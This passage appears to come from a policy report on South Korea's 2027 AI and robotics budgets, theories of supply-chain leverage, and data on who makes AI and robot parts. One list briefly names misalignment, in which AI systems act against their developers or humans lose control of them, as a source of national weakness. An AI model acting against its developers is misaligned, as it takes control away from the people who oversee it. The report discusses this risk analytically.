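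Parliament approved 39.4 trillion won for all government research, only about 75 billion won less than the government proposed, as 정 (2026) reports in *내년 정부 연구개발(R&D) 예산, 39조4000억 확정*. AI research gets 4.0 trillion won of it. The proposal also included a record 3.3 trillion won for new research projects, and 정 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 내년 정부 R&D 예산 39조5000억, 올해보다 11.2%↑*, notes that the government had shortened its review of large new projects from about two years to three months.

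The science ministry's part of the budget is easier to take apart. Its AI spending in 2027 will be 9.4 trillion won, according to 박 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입*, and parliament left that total where the ministry had put it in September. The ministry's September breakdown appears in 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*:

- 5.59 trillion won for leading AI models and technology
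- 1.86 trillion for AI services and their use
- 1.17 trillion for an "inclusive AI society", which includes university courses and an international AI centre
- 0.80 trillion for the ministry's share of the mega-projects

The second and third items mostly fund the spread of existing AI. For example, the ministry will spend 250 billion won on "AI for Everyone", a service that offers the public chatbots and AI agents built on South Korean models. Part of the money will rent about 2,000 Nvidia processors, which officials expect to be enough for 10 million users a day. This isn't an attempt at AGI, though it may be a good use of public money. Without those two items, 6.4 trillion won remains. About 4.7 trillion of that is for a frontier model, and the rest is for smaller and more efficient models, security, data centres, chips and physical AI.

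Most public money for physical AI is outside the science ministry. ZDNet Korea reported in an October headline that the government would raise its physical AI spending from 900 billion won in 2026 to 3.1 trillion in 2027. Park had announced 2.6 trillion won for demonstration projects, so trials in factories, farms and ports appear to account for most of the spending.

South Korea has budgeted about 7.8 trillion won ($5.9 billion) for the frontier model and physical AI in 2027. This is the best estimate of its budget for work most directly related to AGI and physical AI. The sum is large for a country of its size, at just under 1 percent of the national budget, but it is about a third of the 21.3 trillion won that Lee announced and a tiny fraction of the totals from June.

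The 21.3 trillion won may already include the frontier model's 4.7 trillion, so it would be wrong to add the two figures without checking what each contains. Stan (2026), in *'We will invest 21.3 trillion won'*, treats them as separate. But in the speech Stan quotes, Lee said the 21.3 trillion was for "AI and the three megaprojects", which could easily include a model.

The South Korean government expects its revenue to rise by more than 200 trillion won in 2027, mainly because the semiconductor boom has increased corporate and income tax. Most of the Future Response Fund comes from this extra tax, and the fund supplies 8.3 trillion won of the science ministry's budget. The government can therefore nearly double its spending on the mega-projects while reducing its deficit. However, chip profits have fallen sharply in the past, and a programme that runs to 2030 or 2035 also needs money in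 bad years. One record budget is therefore weak evidence that the government could keep spending at this rate.

### From an AGI plan to a frontier model

In January 2025 the science ministry included a 1 trillion won AGI research programme in its plan for the year, as 박 (2025) reported in the news outlet My Daily. In April it chose ten planning projects to do preliminary research on how to develop AGI, with a combined 3.75 billion won for the first year, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Aims for Top 3 in AI* (2025). That is about $2.8 million, or less than 0.4 percent of the announced 1 trillion won. Some of the projects were to receive further support until 2029.

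Beginning with a small planning phase is reasonable, particularly when researchers disagree about what AGI is. But the January announcement alone gave a very misleading idea of what the government was about to spend.

By late 2026 the large sums had gone to other projects, and none of the main AI items the ministry announced for 2027 has AGI in its name. The original programme may continue as a small line of research, or officials may have moved its aims to the frontier model project and the national superintelligence institute called for in the government's action plan. In either case, the trillion won of January 2025 is a poor measure of South Korea's present effort, because the frontier model project will receive nearly five times as much in a single year.

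That project grew out of a competition the government launched in 2025 to develop a national foundation model. Companies received computing power, and the weakest teams dropped out at each stage. The original target was about 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage are still in the competition. Two finalists were to receive 1,000 graphics processors each throughout 2027.

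The competition spread scarce processors among several companies, as 서 notes, so none had enough in the early stages. Its target also moved whenever a foreign laboratory released a better model. The second vice minister of science, Ryu Je-myung, said that global competition had entered a different phase since a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared in April 2026. He asked the competing companies what they would need to reach the frontier, and they said something like the new project.

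The new project, which begins in March 2027, concentrates the money instead. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that the state will invest 4.7 trillion won as equity, possibly in a special company that brings together the country's best model developers. Unlike most grants, a stake gives the state a share of any profit. Ryu wants the public to benefit from the returns, but the public will also share the losses if the company cannot sell its model.

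The draft budget divides the money as follows:

| Item | Won | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin processors | 3.85 trillion | 82% |
| Training data, about a trillion tokens | 0.80 trillion | 17% |
| Training specialists | 0.025 trillion | 1% |

The items add up to 4.675 trillion won, which explains why some reports give 4.6 trillion and others 4.7. The government expects to pay about 0.8 won for each token, a fragment of text or other data that a model learns from. The processors work out at 385 million won each, or about $290,000, which is so high that the sum presumably also covers servers, networking and other equipment.

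Four-fifths of the money for a South Korean model will go towards processors designed by Nvidia, an American company. Owning both the processors and the model would still increase South Korea's autonomy, but the country would depend on Nvidia for the next generation of processors, which matter a great deal if the aim is to stay at the frontier.

Companies that take part must match the government's investment with private money. If they match it won for won, officials can announce a 9.4 trillion won project without spending more public money. Private matching is some evidence that the project can work, because investors who risk their own money have a reason to check. The evidence is weaker when the companies also hope for government contracts, tax relief or cheap land.

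Officials describe the goal differently. Ryu wants to compete with the leading Chinese open-source models, which trail the best American models by some months, while Lee wants world-leading performance. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University asked the government to state its goal and how long it expects development to take, since "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different" (Lee Gyu-lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

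The government is keeping the older competition but putting more emphasis on models for particular industries. Its finalists can join the frontier project or continue on their own. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that both programmes are necessary, because companies and public bodies will probably prefer the frontier model if it succeeds. Choi also warns against paying twice for the same data. The ministry answers that the frontier project is for national security and other problems that existing models can't solve, and that skills from the older competition will help the new project. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the people, but a weaker one for buying duplicate resources.

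### Robots, and two tenfold errors

The sums for physical AI are harder to interpret, partly because some of the English reports contain mistakes. Financial News' *The government will invest 5 trillion won in humanoids and Physical AI* (27 August 2026) lists two main items, 230 billion won for humanoid robots by 2030 and 280 billion won for demonstrations of physical AI in eight sectors. These add up to 510 billion won, about a tenth of the figure in the headline.

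The headline figure is almost certainly right, with the amounts for individual items understated by a factor of ten. Multiplied by ten, the items add up to 5.1 trillion won. The same article puts the demonstrations at 4 trillion won including private and local money, which is much more plausible if the national government is paying 2.8 trillion won than if it is paying 280 billion. Five days later, Park announced 2.6 trillion won for physical AI demonstrations in the 2027 budget, which could hardly come from a programme worth 280 billion won in total.

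Such mistakes are easy to make because Korean groups large numbers by ten thousands and English by thousands. A common Korean unit, the eok, is 100 million, so 340 eok is 34 billion. A translator who writes "340 billion" makes the sum ten times too large.

This probably happened to a project for physical AI world models, led by LG Electronics. Asia Business Daily's *Government Launches Project to Localize Core Physical AI Technologies* reports that the government will invest 34 billion won in it over two years, but the same outlet's *Kick-off Briefing for Physical AI Leading Technology Development Project* gives 340 billion. The smaller figure fits better with similar projects. For example, Asia Business Daily's *South Korea Joins the Humanoid Race* (2026) reports that the government is putting 50.4 billion won over five years into developing a humanoid with its own AI and a solid-state battery.

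The world model project has a budget of 34 billion won and receives about $13 million a year. Its ten members, including LG Electronics, KT, KAIST and Seoul National University, are supposed to raise robots' task completion rate by more than 20 percentage points compared with robots that do not use the model. This target is unusually clear for a public programme, since a laboratory could run the same robot with and without the model and count the successes. The humanoid project receives less, about $8 million a year, and plans to put more than 20 robots into hospitals and care homes.

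The 2027 draft budget added 55 billion won for core physical AI technology, but the government plans to spend almost 50 times as much on demonstrations. This balance is sensible if robots are nearly ready for ordinary work and mainly need customers and practice. If they still lack some basic ability, such as reliable touch or learning new tasks quickly, many of the demonstrations will repeat the same failures.

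The plans for humanoids have also grown. In April 2025 the industry ministry launched an alliance of about 40 companies and universities, with more than 1 trillion won of planned investment by 2030, according to Wowtale's *'K-Humanoid Alliance' Launches to Lead Next-Gen Robotics Revolution* (2025). The August 2026 plan includes 2.3 trillion won of public money by 2030, according to the corrected figures. The second sum may include the first, so adding them could count the same money twice.

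The August plan aims to raise the share of key humanoid parts made in South Korea from 45 percent to 80 percent. A separate budget for components, including sensors and actuators for humanoids, will rise from 11.6 billion won to 62 billion, according to Financial News' *Budget for Key Future-Industry Components to Rise* (2026). The government also plans to buy 1,080 South Korean-made humanoids by 2030 for universities and state research institutes. The August report put the first year's purchase at 250 robots, but Financial News' *The government will directly buy 200 units* (2026), published a week later, put it at 200.

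### South Korea's spending beside other programmes

Japan expects 10.5 trillion yen of public and private investment in physical AI by fiscal 2040. China has a 20-year venture capital fund of roughly 1 trillion yuan. The fund invests in many technologies and robots will receive only part of the money, though reports often call it a robot fund. The United Kingdom has a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware.

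The table converts these sums at 1,328 won to the dollar and at round rates of 150 yen, 7 yuan and £0.75. It spreads each sum evenly over the years it covers, though no government will spend the money that evenly. Several of the South Korean rows overlap.

| Programme | Sum and period | Whose money | Dollars a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea: three mega-projects | 21.3 trillion won, 2027 (proposed) | Public | 16 billion |
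| South Korea: frontier model | 4.7 trillion won, 2027 | Public, with private matching on top | 3.5 billion |
| South Korea: physical AI | 3.1 trillion won, 2027 (proposed) | Public | 2.3 billion |
| South Korea: humanoids | 2.3 trillion won, 2027–2030 (corrected) | Public | 430 million |
| South Korea: world model for robots | 34 billion won, two years | Public | 13 million |
| South Korea: AGI planning projects | 3.75 billion won, 2025 | Public | 2.8 million |
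| Japan: physical AI | 10.5 trillion yen, about 15 years | Public and private | 4.7 billion |
| China: venture fund | 1 trillion yuan, 20 years | Venture fund for many technologies | 7.1 billion |
| United Kingdom: AI hardware | £1.1 billion | National plan | 1.5 billion at most |
| SK Group: AI data centres | 1,000 trillion won, about ten years | Private pledge | 75 billion |

The order changes when spending is compared by year. China's fund is worth about $140 billion in total, almost nine times South Korea's 2027 budget for its mega-projects, but spread over 20 years it comes to less than half as much a year. The annual amount for AI and robots alone would be smaller still, but it can't be separated from the rest of the fund. The fund is only part of China's total spending, since provinces, cities and other funds also pay for robots.

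Japan's figure looks larger than South Korea's for physical AI, but it includes private money and South Korea's does not. If the Japanese state paid a third of it, a share used here only as an illustration, the public part would be about $1.6 billion a year, less than South Korea has proposed for 2027. The comparison depends heavily on the state's share, so the total alone doesn't show which government is spending more.

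SK's pledge is by far the largest sum in the table. If SK keeps it, the group will spend over 20 times as much on data centres each year as the South Korean state will invest in its frontier model in 2027. Companies can cancel such plans when demand falls, so the $75 billion a year is less certain than money in a budget. But even a fifth of it would be about $15 billion a year. A government that wants to influence an industry of this size has to be selective about what it funds, or use laws and purchasing as well as investment.

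### Money budgeted and money spent

Budgets are better evidence of priorities than speeches because ministers have to choose between uses for the same money. The science ministry's AI spending, for example, will rise by 84 percent in 2027, while its budget for other advanced technologies will rise by 16 percent.

A budget is weaker evidence of what a government will spend. South Korea's new fund allows ministers to change its spending plans by up to 20 percent without going back to parliament, though they had wanted 30 percent. Suppliers can also deliver late, companies can fail to raise their matching funds, and a ministry can buy processors before there is enough electricity to run them. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, has urged the government to secure power and water for data centres at the same time as the chips.

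In March 2026 the planning ministry wanted to pay out more than 70 percent of that year's budget for future industries in the first six months, according to Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Minister Im Ki-geun Visits Seongsu-dong Robot Company*. Fast payment helps small robot makers that are short of cash, but it also rewards officials for choosing projects that are ready for funding, which are not always the most needed.

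As soon as South Korea's 2027 budget passed, people in companies and universities questioned what it would achieve. Kim Dong-hwan, who runs the AI company 42Maru, said in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026) that the government should judge the budget by how many companies grow and how much economic value they create, rather than by how much it spends. Park Ji-hwan of ThinkforBL worried that officials in a hurry for results would favour large firms. Kim Kee-eung, an AI professor at KAIST, feared that trying to catch up would leave too little for young researchers working on new ideas.

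Several of those asking for government spending had a commercial interest in it, and calls for the state to buy more domestic AI need particular care. Ko wants public bodies to become the first customers of South Korean AI companies, because start-ups with good technology often cannot win business without a record of earlier sales. A first public order can remove that obstacle, but it also makes sales figures harder to interpret. If the government buys 1,080 humanoids for universities and research institutes, those sales will not show whether factories would pay for them.

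## Theory: when a place in the supply chain gives a country leverage

### Unequal trade and network hubs

Governments that want other countries to depend on them are relying on an argument that the economist Albert Hirschman made in 1945, in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*. Suppose a small country sells half its exports to a large neighbour, but those goods make up only 2 percent of the neighbour's imports. Stopping the trade would hurt the small country far more than the large one. Hirschman argued that the large country can turn this difference into political power, even if nobody created the imbalance on purpose. He traced Germany's trade drive in central and south-eastern Europe to Germany's weak currency, a problem that predated Hitler, but the trade still left those countries exposed to Hitler's government.

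Wagner (1988), in *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*, objected that unequal dependence is not enough to give a country political influence. For example, two countries might gain a combined 100 a year from trade, with the less dependent one already using its strong position to claim 80 through the prices it charges. If it also wants the other's vote at the United Nations, it has to give something back, say 10 of its 80, because it is already getting all that its position can win. The bargain works only if the vote is worth more than 10 to one government and the other would accept less than 10 for it, which does not depend on how unequal the trade is. Hirschman had already doubted, in *Beyond asymmetry* (1978), that trade gave as much influence as his book had implied.

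Wagner's argument suggests that high profits can reduce a government's leverage. If a chip company charges foreign customers nearly all that its chips are worth to them, they lose little when it stops selling, so its government has little to threaten them with. But a sudden stop does more harm, because a factory that has designed its product around a part loses far more in the following months than it would have lost by choosing another part at the start. Wagner allows that an interruption of supply can give a seller more bargaining power than its market power would suggest.

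Hirschman mostly considered pairs of countries, whereas *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) considers whole networks. Networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because a new member gains most by joining the hubs that others already use. SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange payments, had about 500 member firms in 1977 and about 11,000 by 2016. A bank can't easily leave SWIFT unless the banks it deals with leave too. A government with authority over such a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

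A government also needs the right laws and institutions to turn its position into leverage. The United States and its allies could use SWIFT both to watch other countries and to cut them off. The United States could only watch them on the internet, because it had no institutions for ordering companies to cut them off.

Farrell and Newman's theory excludes commodities that have many suppliers and need no network. It also fits some robot parts poorly, such as ball screws, which do not become more useful as more factories buy them. A chip does become more useful when thousands of developers write software for it, and *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that a customer who finds an equivalent chip may still have to rewrite software and retrain engineers.

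Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, adds that governments that control a hub are more likely to attempt coercion because they need less help from allies and can act at lower cost. Control of a hub does not guarantee success, because targets give in for largely the same reasons as under ordinary sanctions. Frequent coercion also gives other countries a reason to build a way around the hub.

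### Five conditions for leverage

Taken together, these arguments suggest that a place in a supply chain gives a country leverage under five conditions:

- few suppliers
- slow replacement
- a greater loss for the buyer than for the seller
- a government able to control the firm
- a credible threat

Only suppliers that would still sell to the buyer during a dispute count as alternatives. Two companies in allied countries may act as a single supplier, while a small rival with an idle factory may be able to supply what the buyer needs. Market share is therefore a rough guide to leverage. Replacement time also depends on how long it takes to test a new part and build new capacity. Drezner expects chokepoints to last longest where production needs enormous fixed investment, and to be fragile where a new invention could make the product obsolete.

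Comparing two countries' losses requires taking into account the size and variety of each economy. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) finds that a country has substantial power over another when it can disrupt a supply chain in which much of the other country's output is concentrated, and its own production is spread more widely. The most powerful disruptions involve goods that take little labour to make but go into products that take a great deal. Withholding these goods loses the seller little business but leaves many workers in the buyer's country without the inputs they need.

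A company can hold a strong position in the supply chain without giving its government equal leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) explains why this gives Europe less influence than one might expect. ASML depends on a laser division in the United States, and American export rules can reach foreign goods that contain American technology, so the US government can influence where the machines are sold. Within the European Union, member states still mainly control their own exports, which slows joint decisions.

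Some AI companies may be hard for any government to control. Segal warns in *The AI Balance of Power* that technology companies could cut weaker states off from data, computing or models on their own initiative, for example in a dispute over tax. The leading laboratories also understand their systems better than regulators do. A country could therefore be home to an indispensable company without gaining much leverage from it.

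Finally, the buyer must believe that the seller's government would carry out its threat, and that supplies would resume if the buyer gave in. A European threat to use ASML against the United States would be hard to believe, because Europe depends on America for security, cloud services and energy. According to Drezner, sanctions work better when the demands are clear and neither side expects many more conflicts. A buyer that does expect more will worry that giving in will invite the next demand. However, the countries that governments most want to coerce are usually those with which they expect further conflicts.

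Drezner also observes that many networks became powerful because nobody saw them as weapons while they were growing, and that countries are warier of joining networks run by states than those run by private firms. This is a problem for a president who promises an "irreplaceable" South Korea, or a British minister who asks for "true leverage", because foreign customers can read their speeches and see what they intend. State ownership of a national AI company could also make those customers wary, even if the state only wanted a share of the profits.

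### What a cut-off costs each side

A simple model shows why replacement time matters so much. Suppose a seller cuts off a share s of a country's supply of some part, and V is the value of everything the country makes each year that needs the part. Substitutes start at zero and grow steadily until they fill the gap after T years. At time t the missing share of supply is s(1 − t/T), so the country loses output at a yearly rate of sV(1 − t/T). If stocks cover the gap for the first K years, the losses begin at K and end at T. Adding them up gives:

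loss = sV(T − K)² / 2T

In this example, the seller cuts off 60 percent of supply (s = 0.6), output worth 100 a year depends on the part, and stocks last half a year. The buyer loses output worth 62.5 if replacement takes three years, and 20 if it takes a year and a half. Halving the replacement time therefore removes more than two-thirds of the loss, because the shortage is both shorter and less severe. Doubling the stocks to last a year, with replacement still taking three years, would only reduce the loss to 40.

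The model makes several assumptions:

- Output falls in proportion to the missing supply. In practice, a country would save its remaining parts for the most valuable uses, which would reduce the loss.
- Losses don't spread. If a missing part also stops factories further down the chain, and V leaves them out, the true loss is larger.
- Substitutes are as good and as cheap as the original, and work on them starts when the supply stops.
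- Substitutes arrive steadily. If none passed its tests until the end of the third year, the loss would be 150 instead of 62.5.

The seller's loss depends on what the part costs. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the danger of a chokepoint is losing the input rather than paying more for it, because many inputs to AI are a small share of the final product's cost. If a part makes up 2 percent of the product's cost, doubling its price raises that cost by about 2 percent, while losing it can stop production.

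In the example, a part worth 2 percent of output would bring the seller 1.2 a year from the sales it cuts off. Assume that the ban lasts until the buyer has a full substitute, and that the buyer then stays away for another ten years out of caution. The two losses compare as follows:

| Replacement time | Buyer's lost output | Seller's lost sales |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 62.5 | 15.6 |
| 1.5 years | 20 | 13.8 |
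| 1.25 years | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| 1 year | 7.5 | 13.2 |

The seller has the advantage unless the buyer can replace the part in less than 15 months, in which case the seller would lose more than the buyer. Most of the seller's loss comes from ten years of lost sales, which a minister can easily ignore during a dispute. If the part were worth 20 percent of the product instead of 2 percent, the seller would lose 156 even with a three-year replacement time, far more than the buyer's 62.5. A cheap but essential part therefore gives more leverage than an expensive one.

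These totals overstate both sides' losses, since each would save some expenses by producing less. They also cover the full length of the ban. A buyer that expects to lose 62.5 might accept a political demand on the first day, if it thought that accepting would do it less harm and trusted the seller not to demand more.

### Frontier models, robot parts and factory data

A frontier model meets some of the conditions very well. Customers usually reach it over the internet and cannot keep a stock of it, so K is zero and the losses begin as soon as access is cut. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide at short notice in June 2026. Because the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, American customers lost access too, which makes such a threat more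 damaging to the country that carries it out.

But customers can often replace a model quickly. Akimitsu finds that use of frontier models is much less concentrated than the supply of the hardware behind them. Customers can also use open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run. No government can take back parameters that a customer has already downloaded. With the same values for s and V, the formula gives a loss of 7.5 for a company that can change models in three months.

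For the hardest work, though, a weaker model is not an adequate substitute. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, on a simulated attack against a company network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed the 32-step attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times in ten. On 41 other tasks, it never achieved the most serious kind of software break-in, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20. Security officials who needed that level of skill would have to wait for a rival to catch up. If that took a year, the loss would be 30 instead of 7.5. A model may therefore give its home government leverage over cyber defence but hardly any over customer service.

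Robot parts have nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses as a source of leverage. They are slow to qualify because a robot maker has to check that a new screw or reducer fits the joint, moves precisely enough and survives long use. A rival that copies the drawings still needs the machines and skills to make the part reliably. However, a robot maker can stockpile a year's supply, which considerably weakens a threat to cut off supply.

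Chinese robot makers buy precision screws from both Germany and Japan, which limits the leverage of each. If Japan alone stopped selling, Chinese companies could order more from Germany. Farrell and Newman expect governments in this position to need a joint policy. V is also still small, because few industries depend on humanoid robots yet. A country that dominates the supply of their parts today may have to wait years before a ban would do serious harm, while Chinese suppliers use those years to improve.

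Much of Japan's factory data is scattered or unwritten, which makes it hard to copy but also hard to sell. A foreign factory that has never bought the data will not stop working without it. A customer that buys a model trained on the data can keep using its copy after the supplier withdraws. The supplier can withhold only improvements, so the customer's immediate loss is close to zero.

A continuing service would give Japan more leverage. If a foreign plant relied on a Japanese company to adjust its robots every week, ending the service would soon cause trouble. The company would also see how the plant worked, an example of the panopticon effect. But such access is a reason for foreign governments to be suspicious of imported robots that send data back to their manufacturers, whichever country makes them.

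### How AGI could change national power

AGI could also affect national power in ways that have little to do with supply chains. Without predicting when AGI will arrive, CNAS considers five mechanisms by which the United States or China could gain or lose power as the technology develops:

1. faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
2. a greater say in what information people around the world receive
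3. new kinds of military power
4. serious misalignment, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions, or humans losing control of them
5. the political consequences that follow from AGI

Misalignment could leave the country that built AGI weaker than before. Growth from AGI would help that country, but if it only produced more for itself, other countries would not depend on it more. CNAS warns that AGI would not automatically bring a country power.

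*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* considers whether the leading country could become dominant through economic growth alone. If two economies both grow at a steady 3 percent a year, a one-year lead makes the first about 3 percent larger, and that ratio stays constant. But if AGI makes growth accelerate, the same one-year lead produces a larger gap. The leader is twice as large once the economies double every year, and four times as large once they double every six months. RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in AGI that reinforces itself and lasts.

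This is a serious reply to CNAS, but it holds only if growth accelerates enough and rivals fail to catch up by copying. The leader would also need chips, minerals and machines at an accelerating rate. Unless it made them all itself, the few foreign suppliers of a scarce part might have more leverage during the boom than before it. For a middle-sized country that expected explosive growth, a factory that is hard to copy could be a better investment than an AI model that is nearly the best.

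### A model near the frontier but behind it

South Korea plans to spend 4.7 trillion won on a frontier model in 2027, and its vice minister hopes to match Chinese models that trail the best American ones. A model that trails the best gives its owner little leverage over other countries, because foreign customers who lose access can switch to a better model or a free one. Negele and colleagues put European companies 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, and no one appears to fear losing access to those companies' models.

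Keeping such a position is also expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski cite figures showing that the cost of frontier training multiplies by between 2 and 3.5 each year. Even at the lower rate, a country would have to spend 32 times as much after five years to hold its place. Segal thinks the gap could widen further if the leaders use AI to improve their own AI, and that middle powers might then never catch up.

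The best defence of these models is that they make their owners harder to threaten. In the earlier example, a country that lost access to a foreign model would lose 30 over a year. If a domestic model could take over four-fifths of the work immediately, the loss would fall to 6, and the country could refuse a political demand that it would otherwise have accepted. This is strategic autonomy, but it does improve the country's bargaining position, because a threat to cause a small loss is weak.

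A country with its own model also has more power as a customer, because a government with no alternative can hardly threaten to exclude American companies. Negele and colleagues argue that these companies will need foreign markets to recover their training costs, so the European Union could demand guaranteed access or promises of computing capacity in return for letting them sell there.

A country's own AI model may also attract some foreign demand. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes "technological swing states", which gain influence by dealing with both the United States and China without committing to either. A South Korean or European model could appeal to governments that worry the United States might cut them off but don't trust Chinese software. They might accept a slightly worse model if they thought they were less likely to lose access to it. The supplier's influence would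 come from offering these governments a choice, and it would shrink as soon as the supplier began making threats of its own.

However, a country can get much of the same protection more cheaply. If it ran an existing open-weight model on its own computers and that model could take over 70 percent of the work, the loss in the example would be 9. A far more expensive national model would reduce the loss only from 9 to 6. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as part of a broader strategy that also includes domestic control over running AI, agreed guarantees of access and capacity shared between countries. They consider these forms of sovereignty achievable for many states, unlike training models at the leaders' pace.

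They also warn that open-weight models are more vulnerable to political decisions than people assume. Many of the best are Chinese, and if China stopped publishing them, or Washington pressed its allies to stop using them, a national model would be worth much more. A second-rank national model is therefore best justified as insurance against losing both foreign services and new open-weight releases. How much a government spends on it should depend on how likely that loss is and how much important work the free models can't do.

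### Whether AI would shorten replacement times

Akimitsu argues that AI is changing how easily producers can substitute one input for another. Advanced AI would plausibly weaken many existing chokepoints by helping buyers replace lost inputs, though this is an inference, not a measured result. Software should be the easiest to replace. If AI can rewrite programs for a different chip in days, much of the cost of leaving the old supplier disappears.

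Physical goods would change more slowly. Suppose that replacing a part takes a year of design, six months of testing and eighteen months of building a factory. If AI cut the design work to two months and changed nothing else, the replacement time would fall from 36 months to 26, and the buyer's loss in the earlier example would fall from 62.5 to about 38. To cut the time much further, engineers would have to test parts and build factories faster. Capable robots might speed up construction, but an accelerated wear test can miss faults that appear only after years of use.

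AI may also increase the amount of output that depends on each part. If twice as much output needed the part by then, the loss would be about 77, larger than before AI shortened the design work. Chips and electrical equipment are likely candidates, because widespread use of AI increases demand for both. A chokepoint would weaken if AI can easily redesign the product involved, but it might become more powerful for a time if the product is a material or machine that AI needs in growing quantities.

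The country with the best AI would probably benefit first, because it could replace its foreign suppliers before they could replace it. This is a risk for Japan and South Korea, which supply the United States and China with parts and materials. AI could also change when governments make threats. Drezner expects governments to be more reluctant to use a chokepoint that innovation could soon destroy, since coercion encourages the target to innovate. But a government that expects to lose the chokepoint within a few years anyway has less to lose by using it now.

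## Supply-chain data: who makes what for AI and robots

### The Cambridge map of the AI supply chain

Whether Japan or South Korea is hard to replace depends partly on which companies make each part and where they make it. In November 2026 a team at the University of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy published data on this for AI. Their *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements. An element is a distinct input, capability, service or condition that AI needs, such as helium, chip design or data-centre capacity. The layers run from minerals and very pure gases through wafers, chips and servers to trained models, and a few cover things that affect every stage, such as shipping routes. The team found almost 800 companies in the chain, across 56 countries and territories, according to Europa Press' *Un estudio revela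 que un tercio de la cadena de suministro global* (2026).

A country holds a "position" in an element if a supplier has its headquarters there, if production takes place there, or both. Headquarters and production are often in different countries. Swiss companies account for nine positions, but only one of the 137 activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has one position through its own companies and four through production on its territory, including plants that package and test chips for other firms. In a dispute, the Swiss government could pressure a head office but not a factory abroad. The Vietnamese government could close a plant, but it could not stop the foreign owner from moving the work elsewhere. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of link proves that a government controls the activity. A company's owner may also be in another country. The chip designer Arm, for example,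 has its headquarters in Cambridge but belongs mostly to SoftBank, a Japanese company.

Japan comes second to the United States in this count. *Третину глобального ланцюга постачань AI уряди не помічають* (Компьютерное Обозрение, 2026), a Ukrainian trade magazine's account of the study, reports that 101 Japanese companies work in 69 of the 137 elements, from silicon wafers to chip testing, which puts Japan ahead of China. However, Liu and Turobov describe China as holding multiple positions in most or all layers, and Japan as present in many layers with fewer elements in each. That is hard to reconcile with a higher total for Japan, unless the team counted only headquarters in one comparison and also included production in the other. The order of Japan and China is therefore less certain than the finding that both work in a very large part of the chain.

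The method also measures breadth better than strength. A country gets one position for each element its companies supply, whether several companies supply it or a single company has 95 percent of the world market. A country with 69 positions could have a near-monopoly in ten of them or in none.

### Positions that AI policies leave out

The Cambridge team compared these positions with 117 policy and regulatory documents from 43 countries and territories, the EU and the OECD. For each element a document mentioned, they recorded whether the government meant to fund, restrict or monitor it, impose obligations, make the activity easier, or only state an ambition.

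About a third of all mentions concerned four elements: public subsidy, venues for setting standards, rules on where data is held, and national or specialist datasets. If governments had spread their attention evenly, those four would have received about 3 percent of mentions. About a third of the elements, around 46, did not appear in any document. Most of these are in what the team calls the "physical middle" of the chain, which includes designing, packaging and testing chips and building AI servers. For example, policies hardly ever mention the software engineers use to design AI chips, although Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA dominate that market.

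Japan's documents name three of its 69 elements and Britain's name three of its 41. The researchers call this mismatch a "universal pattern", and they include South Korea among the countries with more influence over AI production than their governments realise. The policies of China, the United States and the EU are among those that name elements in more layers.

Siyi Liu, the lead author, concludes that many governments do not know their own strengths and weaknesses in the chain. That may be true of some, but a government can know about something without putting it in an AI strategy. Japan's current AI plan lists chipmaking equipment and materials among the country's assets, a category that could cover dozens of elements without naming any. British ministers know about Arm, since Liz Kendall used it as an example in her speech on leverage. A trade ministry may handle a chemical under export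 law and see no reason to mention it in an AI plan. The comparison is good evidence that AI strategies neglect the middle of the chain, but weaker evidence that governments don't know their position in it. The neglect is still harmful if the officials who write the strategy also decide what to fund.

The team has produced a toolkit for governments that want to audit their positions, partly to help them decide when to add suppliers and when to replace a foreign one with domestic production. The team considers complete "AI sovereignty", in which a nation runs its whole supply chain alone, impossible. In RIETI's *AI Supply Chains*, a talk for the Japanese research institute, the historian Chris Miller similarly argued that even the United States and China are far from self-sufficient in semiconductors, as is every other country. Asia Business Daily's *CSIS on South Korea's AI Strategy* reports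 that CSIS, a Washington think tank, came to the same conclusion about South Korea, despite the country's dominance in semiconductors.

### A humanoid robot, part by part

The Cambridge map ends with trained models, so it is of limited use for a robot's joints and hands. Chang and colleagues' study for MERICS lists the parts of a humanoid and the companies that make them. The table combines that list with their evidence for each lead.

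| Part | Strongest suppliers | Evidence for the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Reducers | Japan, Europe and the United States; Chinese makers such as Leaderdrive are gaining | Analysts' grades |
| Precision screws | Germany and Japan; Chinese makers such as Hengli are gaining | An estimate that three companies supply 90% of special ball screws |
| Motors | Japan, Europe and the United States; Chinese makers such as Leadshine are gaining | Analysts' grades |
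| Rare earths for motor magnets | China | Its dominance of the supply chain for electric vehicles |
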